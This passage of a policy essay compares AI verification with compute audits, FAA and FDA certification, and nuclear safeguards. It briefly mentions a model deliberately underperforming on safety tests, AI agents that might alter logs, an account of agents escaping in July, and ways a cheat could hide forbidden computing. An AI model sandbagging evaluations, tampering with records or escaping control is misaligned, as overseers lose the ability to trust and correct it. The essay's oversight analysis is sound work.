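If it means 6% of a company's total compute, how much it matters depends on the rule. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%, about a third more than it reported. Under the AI Futures Project's earlier, stricter rule, which leaves 5% for making models more capable, the true figure could be 11%, more than double the limit. For the company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which would take about 16 months to reach the cap of 10^26 operations. The disclosures could therefore support a broad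 slowdown of research, but they would be too imprecise on their own to enforce a tight cap.

Classifying work as safety or capabilities may be the largest source of error. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work any experiment to improve algorithms or data, the training of more capable models, and the internal inference that supports these. They also include work that improves both safety and capabilities, but admit that they can't give a precise definition. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful and more useful as a research assistant. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can help a safety team detect deception and help another team generate better training data.

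They argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter much, as long as a company can't use the exempt compute to greatly increase AI capabilities. That test is sensible, but an auditor may not be able to apply it until the research has finished. A company under a 20% limit would also have a strong incentive to describe doubtful projects as safety work, and its researchers might sincerely believe the description.

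The 30 published projects would give outsiders some protection against false labelling, because the company would choose them at random in proportion to the compute they used. If falsely labelled projects took up 10% of the exempt research compute, the chance that at least one appeared in a given disclosure would be about 96%. At 2%, the chance would be 45%, rising to 97% over six disclosures, or 12 weeks. These odds hold only if readers would recognise capabilities research from the company's own description of it. An auditor who could open the code and question the researchers would be more likely to recognise it.

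### What an audit record should contain

A long series of favourable reports would reveal little, because either a safe company or a lax auditor could produce them. Auditing five developers once a year would also produce only 50 audits in a decade, too few to show whether auditing prevents rare disasters.

An oversight body could learn more by planting faults. With the consent of a few directors, it could have employees mislabel a research project, leave a training run out of the log, skip a required check before a release or give the auditors a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour. The auditors would know that such faults might exist, but not where or how many. If they found 45 of 50, the body could be fairly confident that they detect between 78 and 97% of faults of that kind. It should also publish their false accusations. For some audits, a second team with the same access should repeat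 the work without seeing the first report. If two competent teams often disagree, the conclusion depends too much on who was hired.

The record should also follow events after each audit. When a serious incident occurs, investigators should note whether the auditors had warned of the cause, examined it and missed it, or never had access to it. Frequent lack of access would justify demanding more, while frequent misses would point to poor methods. The record should track contract renewals too. If auditors who published damaging findings lost their clients more often than those who didn't, the rules on independence would have failed.

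Compute disclosures would build a record much faster, because five companies reporting every two weeks would produce 130 a year. The claimed 6% error is also easy to test. A hired team inside a cooperating company could disguise a known amount of capabilities work, using outside chips, false labels and customers without transcripts, while the auditors tried to estimate its true share. If their estimates stayed within six percentage points over many attempts, governments could allow for that margin when setting limits.

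## What aviation and medical devices show about certification

A manufacturer can't sell an airliner or a heart valve in the United States until a government agency agrees it is safe enough. People who want similar rules for AI often cite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both agencies depend heavily on evidence from the manufacturer, and both have allowed dangerous products onto the market.

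### From a design to a working airliner

An airliner needs three certificates, according to Elias's report for Congress, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The FAA issues a type certificate for the design after reviewing engineering data, inspections and tests. A production certificate covers the factory. Each finished aircraft gets an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design. After that, airlines must report serious defects, and the FAA can order every operator to inspect, repair or replace a part.

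FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets limits on how often a system may fail, depending on what would happen if it did:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overworked crew that may make mistakes, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
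| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the last figure to a goal of fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft can fail fatally in about 100 ways, each must occur no more than once in a billion hours.

Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without that failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both do so in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if the same ice can block both sensors, so the FAA doesn't accept the calculation alone. It also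 requires, with very narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

Failure rates are less useful for software, which doesn't wear out. A flaw in the code produces the same error whenever the same conditions arise. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, therefore requires more checking when a failure would be more serious. At the strictest level, developers trace the code to written requirements and test every condition in every decision. Suppose a program pushes an aircraft's nose down when the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. These checks can find code that departs from the requirements, but the requirements themselves may be wrong.

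From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on a US passenger jet killed more than one person. Certification deserves some of the credit, along with better pilot training, better air traffic control, and the many lessons airlines learned from earlier accidents.

### Investigators and confidential reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation of major crashes instead of the FAA, because the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to them. The NTSB is an independent agency that can recommend changes but not impose them. It investigates to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

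Investigators can also learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976, the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

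### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long delegated much of its work to manufacturers. Boeing pays the employees, known as authorised representatives, who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's Seattle certification office, which mainly oversees Boeing, had about 40 staff in 2021.

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, under pressure from a new Airbus model. The FAA had certified the original 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as the twelfth amendment to that design. The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down automatically.

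The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In November 2012, MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

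In 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might require more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra training. If the FAA required simulator training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX, or between $200 million and nearly $400 million in total.

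The assumption about pilots also affected how closely the FAA examined the software. If pilots could correct a malfunction in time, it wouldn't be catastrophic, and the rule against catastrophic single failures wouldn't apply. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and let it act on data from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the direction of the airflow. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. A representative raised concerns about this in 2016, but colleagues dismissed them and the representative did not tell the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

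In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed and did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Hours later, it got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. In September, according to Elias, the FAA delegated to Boeing the certification of the computer that ran MCAS. The FAA certified the MAX on March 8, 2017.

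On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the tail's stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the mechanics but didn't mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew was flying the same aircraft when MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

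The FAA told pilots how to respond to the problem. In late November it calculated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 crashes over its life. The estimated death rate was about 27 times the FAA's limit. But the agency expected the new instructions to contain the risk until July 2019, and it let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, MCAS caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

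The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA could legally have refused the certificate, but Boeing controlled the evidence that would have justified refusing. A simulator test run by the FAA with ordinary airline pilots could have exposed Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds.

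### Reforms after the crashes

The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty over charges that it had deceived the FAA. Congress had passed a certification law the month before. It prohibits companies from interfering with authorised representatives and requires manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks. It also repeals parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to delegate more.

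The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes the agency's changes. FAA staff now approve or reject each new authorised representative at companies that certify their own designs, and the representatives can speak to FAA officials at any time. A company that wants to amend an approved design must disclose all new and changed systems in a single document at the start. Experts who do not work on a project review it for dangers its team may have missed.

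Congress kept delegation, which a Transportation Department committee had judged appropriate and effective. The same committee concluded that a completely new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer, and asked instead for more attention to how changed parts affect the rest of the aircraft. The department's Office of Inspector General still lists as open two of the 14 recommendations it made, including one to update the rule on changes to existing designs.

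### Medical devices and the similarity route

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive implant called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple products such as bandages, and most Class I devices only have to meet general rules. Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and most Class II devices need FDA clearance. Class III includes heart valves and generally requires premarket approval, which usually means the manufacturer has to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

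Clearance, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, is quicker. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA may have cleared that device because it resembled an even earlier one, so small differences can add up to a product quite unlike anything doctors have tested.

Two metal hip implants from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, show the difference between the routes. One, which capped the patient's own bone, needed premarket approval, and the FDA refused it in 2009 after reviewing the company's clinical data. The other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. It was also a Class III device, but because similar hips had been on sale before 1976, a legal exception had allowed the FDA to clear it without a clinical trial. Both implants had metal surfaces that rubbed together and shed particles that could damage the surrounding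 tissue. DePuy recalled both in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British data, about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. The FDA ended the exception for such hips in 2016.

Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can require further studies after a device goes on sale. The British figure came from a national registry of joint replacements. Because a registry also records successful operations, researchers can calculate a failure rate from it, which they can't do from complaints alone.

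### Approving software changes in advance

Unlike a hip implant, AI software may change after the FDA approves it. If every update needed a new application, manufacturers would either leave known errors in place or wait months to correct them. To avoid this, the FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the original product. Its current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

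Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the manufacturer uses such a plan to describe the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and validate them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Other changes may still need a new application. Manufacturers can use these plans for devices that needed premarket approval, devices cleared because they are similar to one already on the market, and new kinds of device with no similar one on the market.

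Suppose a program looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 test scans and does no worse for any age group. The company could not release a version that found only 94%. It would also need to submit a new application for a version that looked for tumours as well, however well that version performed, because the plan covers only strokes.

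### An FDA for AI, and the safety case

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier AI. Only developers of the largest projects would need permission, first before large-scale training and again before deployment. The paper makes ten recommendations and describes seven of them as necessary for such a system to work. It also notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 devices that use AI.

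Most of those devices do one job, so the FDA can assess how well each does it. A general-purpose model might write a contract, search for flaws in a bank's software and advise a patient. No application for approval could list everything customers will do with it.

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes certifying companies rather than models. Legislators and officials wrote several thresholds for which models to regulate before developers began to rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, so those thresholds missed the first reasoning models. If future models learn continually, it may become unclear which version a regulator has approved. Regulators may not have to choose between certifying products and certifying companies, since in aviation the FAA certifies the design, the factory and each finished aircraft.

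Another proposal borrows the safety case from engineering. The developer has to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use, instead of completing a checklist. The developer divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it won't enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. The developer could support this with tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge, and with evidence that filters would block the relevant answers. If reviewers found that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests, the argument would depend entirely on the filters.

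MIRI's *Summary* mentions safety cases as an option for AI and says they are common in airlines, oil and gas, and medical devices. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A safety case is reliable only if its authors and reviewers are willing to raise doubts. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed that the Nimrod was safe. For AI developers, much of the evidence would also have to come from tests of the model, and MIRI judges that in 2026 AI abilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

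### What carries over to AI

Independent investigation of AI accidents should work even without a theory of how the models think. Crash investigators used recorded flight data to reconstruct what MCAS had done. An AI accident board could do much the same with a company's logs, if it had the power to demand them and neither the company nor its AI agents could have altered them. A board separate from the company and the regulator could have checked OpenAI's account of how its agents escaped in July.

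Confidential reporting is also easy to copy. Any AI company could send reports of near misses to an outside body that removes the names and warns other companies. Pilots have an unusually strong reason to report hazards because they are aboard the aircraft. AI employees often own shares in the company they would be reporting on, so they would need stronger legal protection.

Staged approval requires only a way to stop a release between stages. A regulator could let 1,000 customers use a model for a month before allowing a million to. But these stages begin after the company has trained the model and perhaps used it internally, so *Certified Safe* calls for a regulatory decision before training as well. Enforcing that decision would require the compute monitoring described earlier. Withdrawing a model would also be harder than grounding an aircraft. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX flown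 by US airlines with one order because airlines can't hide or copy airliners, but a stolen model could keep running anywhere.

The FDA's change plans might suit small, frequent updates to AI models. A company could agree on permitted changes and test limits in advance, and an auditor could use cryptographic commitments to confirm that the model on sale was a version that had passed the tests. The plans would work poorly for a major training run, because developers often can't predict what new abilities it will produce.

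Approving AI models by comparing them with earlier versions would be especially dangerous. The MAX and the ASR XL both reached the public as variations on older products. Suppose a regulator accepts a new version of a model whenever it is no more than 5% better than the last one at finding flaws in other people's software. After 15 weekly updates, or less than four months, the model could be more than twice as good at it. Each version should also have to stay within a fixed limit.

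Numerical failure targets are the hardest part of certification to transfer to AI. Suppose a developer tests a model in three million conversations and finds no dangerous failure. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million, provided that real conversations resemble the tests. If customers have a billion conversations a day, there could be as many as 1,000 failures daily. Attackers would also search for the failures, and an update could change the rate.

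Aircraft engineers get far lower failure rates by combining independent parts, but a second copy of an AI model shares all the first one's flaws. Using a different model as a monitor helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest if the two learned from similar data. The test coverage in DO-178C doesn't help much either, because a neural network's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, and no written requirement explains what any individual weight is for.

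An AI certificate from one country might not satisfy a rival. Countries generally accept each other's type certificates under bilateral agreements, so most of the world had relied on the FAA's judgement of the MAX. After the crashes, China made its own decisions, and in July 2021, eight months after the FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again, its officials were still negotiating the terms of their own test flights.

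Both systems also grew largely in response to accidents. The FAA was founded in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Medical device regulation followed injuries from the Dalkon Shield, and the aviation reforms of 2020 followed 346 deaths on the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators can learn from accidents when the harm from each one is limited and the next product can be made safer. If the worst AI accidents could be irreversible, regulators would have to learn mostly from near misses.

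### Forecasting failures before release

A regulator could test whether certifiers understand AI models well enough to set numerical targets. Before each major release, the certifiers would list the serious failures they expected, estimate how often each would occur per million uses, and deposit the forecasts with a third party. Six months later, independent investigators would compare the forecasts with the company's logs and with confidential incident reports. If, over ten releases, nine in ten of the actual rates were within a factor of ten of the forecasts, the regulator could start setting limits for the more common failures.

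The investigators should also count the serious incidents that were missing from the list. If those made up a third of the total, a low combined estimate for the listed risks would not be very reassuring. Even excellent forecasts of common failures would not establish the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

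## What nuclear safety and nuclear inspection show

Nuclear engineers were estimating the probability of reactor disasters before any large commercial reactor had melted down, and nuclear inspectors have been checking on governments for more than sixty years. People who want to regulate AI borrow from both fields, often without distinguishing between them. A safety regulator tries to prevent accidents, which the owner of a power station also wants to avoid. IAEA safeguards inspectors look for governments that secretly take nuclear material for weapons, so they have to allow for being deceived.

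### Reactor safety and the industry's own inspectors

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a reactor. Under the traditional procedure, it applied for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, so the NRC could still refuse to let a finished plant operate. NRC inspectors work full-time at every nuclear power station, and the agency can order a plant to shut down.

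Reactor designers practise defence in depth, which means they put another barrier behind each one that might fail. In a typical reactor, ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes surround the pellets, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a reinforced concrete building surrounds the vessel. Emergency pumps and backup generators keep the fuel cool if the normal coolant or power supply fails.

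Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often all of this would fail. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply each event's frequency by the probabilities of the failures that would have to follow. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in one such case in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case in ten. That sequence would melt the core once in 200,000 years. Engineers add up all the sequences they can think of, and the NRC wants the total below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

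The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five large ones have melted down, about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami in 2011 flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't supervise Fukushima, but its own calculations can also be wrong if a single cause disables every backup, as ice can disable all of an aircraft's sensors.

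The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant began on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The concrete building kept nearly all the radiation inside. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors knew about the Davis-Besse incident, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

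That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make sure plants learned from each other. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches the operators at work and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but has announced them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, which embarrasses the head of a badly run plant in front of their peers.

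Companies accepted this partly because another meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". They also had money at stake, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums. Most companies had regional monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing their methods.

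Peer pressure worked best when the government backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors for changes, and the two top executives left. But INPO's visiting teams and the NRC's resident inspectors both missed severe corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick.

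AI companies also have some stake in each other's safety, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and few would willingly let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks. A body like INPO might still find careless practices that a government auditor would overlook, but China would have no reason to rely on grades that American companies gave each other in private.

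### How the IAEA accounts for plutonium

The IAEA's safeguards work much like financial auditing. A plant takes its opening stock of nuclear material, adds what it received and subtracts what it shipped out. The result should match the stock at the end of the period. Inspectors compare these accounts with the government's reports and measure samples of the material. They also attach seals to containers and install cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

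The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. How quickly inspectors need to notice that this much is missing depends on its form:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | IAEA's detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
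| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the conversion times assume the state already has every facility it needs and has practised with substitute materials. The time allowed for detection should therefore roughly match the conversion time, but for metal it is much longer. If inspections are a month apart, a state that took 8 kg of plutonium the day after one inspection could have the weapon parts ready about three weeks before the next.

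Measurement error also limits what the accounts can detect. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in liquids and powders. An error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore watches for "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), its term for disguising a theft as ordinary measurement error. The glossary also lists tricks such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing fuel with dummies.

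Chips are easier to count than the nuclear material in a reprocessing plant, where 1% can be lost in the pipes. Measuring what the chips did is more like accounting for that material. If a power meter leaves 5.9% of a data centre's possible computing unexplained, a cheat could hide forbidden computing in that share, much as one could hide diverted material in the plant's losses.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

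Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. Throughout the 1980s inspectors visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings at the same site and elsewhere. The programme employed thousands of people, yet foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it, which suggests that a large secret AI project might not leak either.

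After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors later learned that in 1990 Iraq had also started a crash effort to take uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking, hoping to build a bomb before anyone could stop it.

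The existing agreements covered all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, but the IAEA had mainly checked declared sites. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The IAEA could make some of the necessary changes under the powers it already had, but others needed new legal authority, which states could grant by signing the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that signs must report uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

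The IAEA also gave states a reason to be open. If it finds no sign of undeclared activity in a country that has adopted the protocol, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use and inspect some declared plants less intensively. An AI agreement could similarly reduce visits to a country's data centres if it let inspectors search elsewhere.

### Inspecting a rival's weapons

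Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complains that people writing about AI switch between IAEA safeguards and arms control without distinguishing them. Safeguards check that one country's civilian programme stays civilian, whereas in arms control the states that sign a treaty check each other. The difference matters because the United States and China have never accepted full safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions about the five recognised nuclear-weapon states covered only selected facilities. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have more in common with the missile treaties than with IAEA safeguards.

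Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes an early failure of such negotiations. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, since inspectors might also be spies. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

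The two countries did accept intrusive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, a problem described in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors lived outside the gate of the factory that assembled the SS-25 and could X-ray the containers leaving it. At missile bases they could measure neutron radiation, which differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without learning how a warhead worked.

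Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Violations of a treaty without inspections can go unnoticed for much longer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years. AI negotiators would be trying to revive verification when many governments have been abandoning it.

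### Daley's feedback loop

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. The article draws three lessons from arms control about how this could go wrong.

Daley takes the first, the tradeoff between transparency and security, from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Its severity depends on the technology. Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian industry. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and to find out, an inspector must enter a factory full of trade secrets. An AI cluster is as easy to see from outside as a silo, but what it is being used for is as hard to determine as with a fermenter.

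Better instruments may not solve this, because they may also be more useful for spying. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or its chips break down, especially if a rival combines the reports with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the data and analyse it later with more capable AI.

The last warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. During the test-ban debate, American opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult, but opponents treated the possibility as a reason to reject the whole treaty.

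Daley's main contribution is to connect these problems. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley thinks negotiators can slow this loop but not break it. They could design monitoring so that each side can confirm what the other has learned, and have a trusted panel test alleged ways of cheating before anyone uses them to demand more access. Starting joint technical tests before governments commit to positions would also help.

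Experiments could resolve some of the doubt about spying. In 1988 American scientists set up instruments at the Soviet nuclear test site, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada, to see whether both could measure the size of an explosion. Two years later, a limit on underground tests that the countries had signed in 1974 took effect. For AI, each side could give the other access to a data centre containing no real secrets and run forbidden training there on some days but not others. The visiting team would try to identify those days and guess whatever else it could, such as how many experiments the host had run and which chips had failed. If the team identified the training days but guessed the rest no better than outsiders using public information, Daley's loop would be much weaker.

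### Krawec's comparison of IAEA tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asks which of the IAEA's working methods would suit AI, leaving aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The paper assesses 24 tools by how difficult they would be technically, whether they would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use them and how soon they could start. It discusses three in detail:

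| IAEA tool | What the IAEA does | AI version | Krawec's feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects news, research papers, images and other public material twice a day, and analysts check and label it | A public database of model releases, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High, because it needs nobody's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Accepts extra information from states, such as trade in uranium ore concentrate | Companies publish incidents, outside audits and results of attacks on their own models | Medium, because companies must be willing |
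| Physical Inventory Listing | Requires an itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of the chips, memory and other hardware in each data centre | Low, because a central body must have the power to demand it |

These ratings describe how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. Voluntary reports are easy to obtain because the company chooses what to put in them. The inventory is the hardest to get, but without it inspectors have nothing to count. But a national government could demand inventories from its own companies without waiting for an international body.

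Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing information from three streams: what states report, what inspectors find, and public or other outside sources. For AI, comparing two streams could reveal errors only if both were precise enough. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so if a company declared 100,000 chips, they could reveal the discrepancy at a site built for 200,000, but not at one built for 120,000.

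### Chips are only partly like plutonium

Advanced chips, like weapons material, can be counted because they are scarce, very few plants can make them, and a registry can track them from one owner to the next. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls at least threefold a year. If the plutonium requirement fell threefold a year, 8 kg would become about 33 grams after five years.

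Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, which helps them tell reactor fuel from weapons material. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. Examining a chip can't show whether it was used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so the verifier has to record the work as it happens. Finding a violation afterwards is also less useful than recovering stolen plutonium, because people can copy the model's weights.

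Harack and colleagues reject the assumption that digital checks are harder than physical ones, pointing out that the internet already depends on cryptographic checks that work worldwide. Cryptography also resolves the worry about secrets, as Lawfare argues, provided that both sides trust the machines doing the checking, but governments would still need another way to decide which computations to forbid.

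Another common objection is that private companies control AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions, but releasing a powerful model to the public has no nuclear equivalent. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Private ownership doesn't by itself prevent inspection, since private companies run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects. But American law made nuclear materials a government monopoly in 1946 and only later admitted private companies, under licence. With AI, governments would have to impose controls on companies that already have the technology and millions of customers.

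The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, which is useful throughout the economy. This is a fair objection to a simple cap on chips, which would restrict medical research along with dangerous training. It is a weaker objection to inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already applies to ordinary chemical factories. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system and closing its gaps later, as the IAEA did after Iraq.

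### From the first proposal to the Additional Protocol

The nuclear system took half a century to reach its present form, and most of the major steps followed a shock:

| Year | Step | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refuses | The atomic bombing of Japan in 1945 |
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA | Soviet and British bomb tests, and President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian technology |
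| 1961 | The IAEA adopts its first safeguards rules, for small reactors | Growing exports of research reactors |
| 1968 | Governments sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty | China's first bomb test in 1964, and fear that many more countries would follow |
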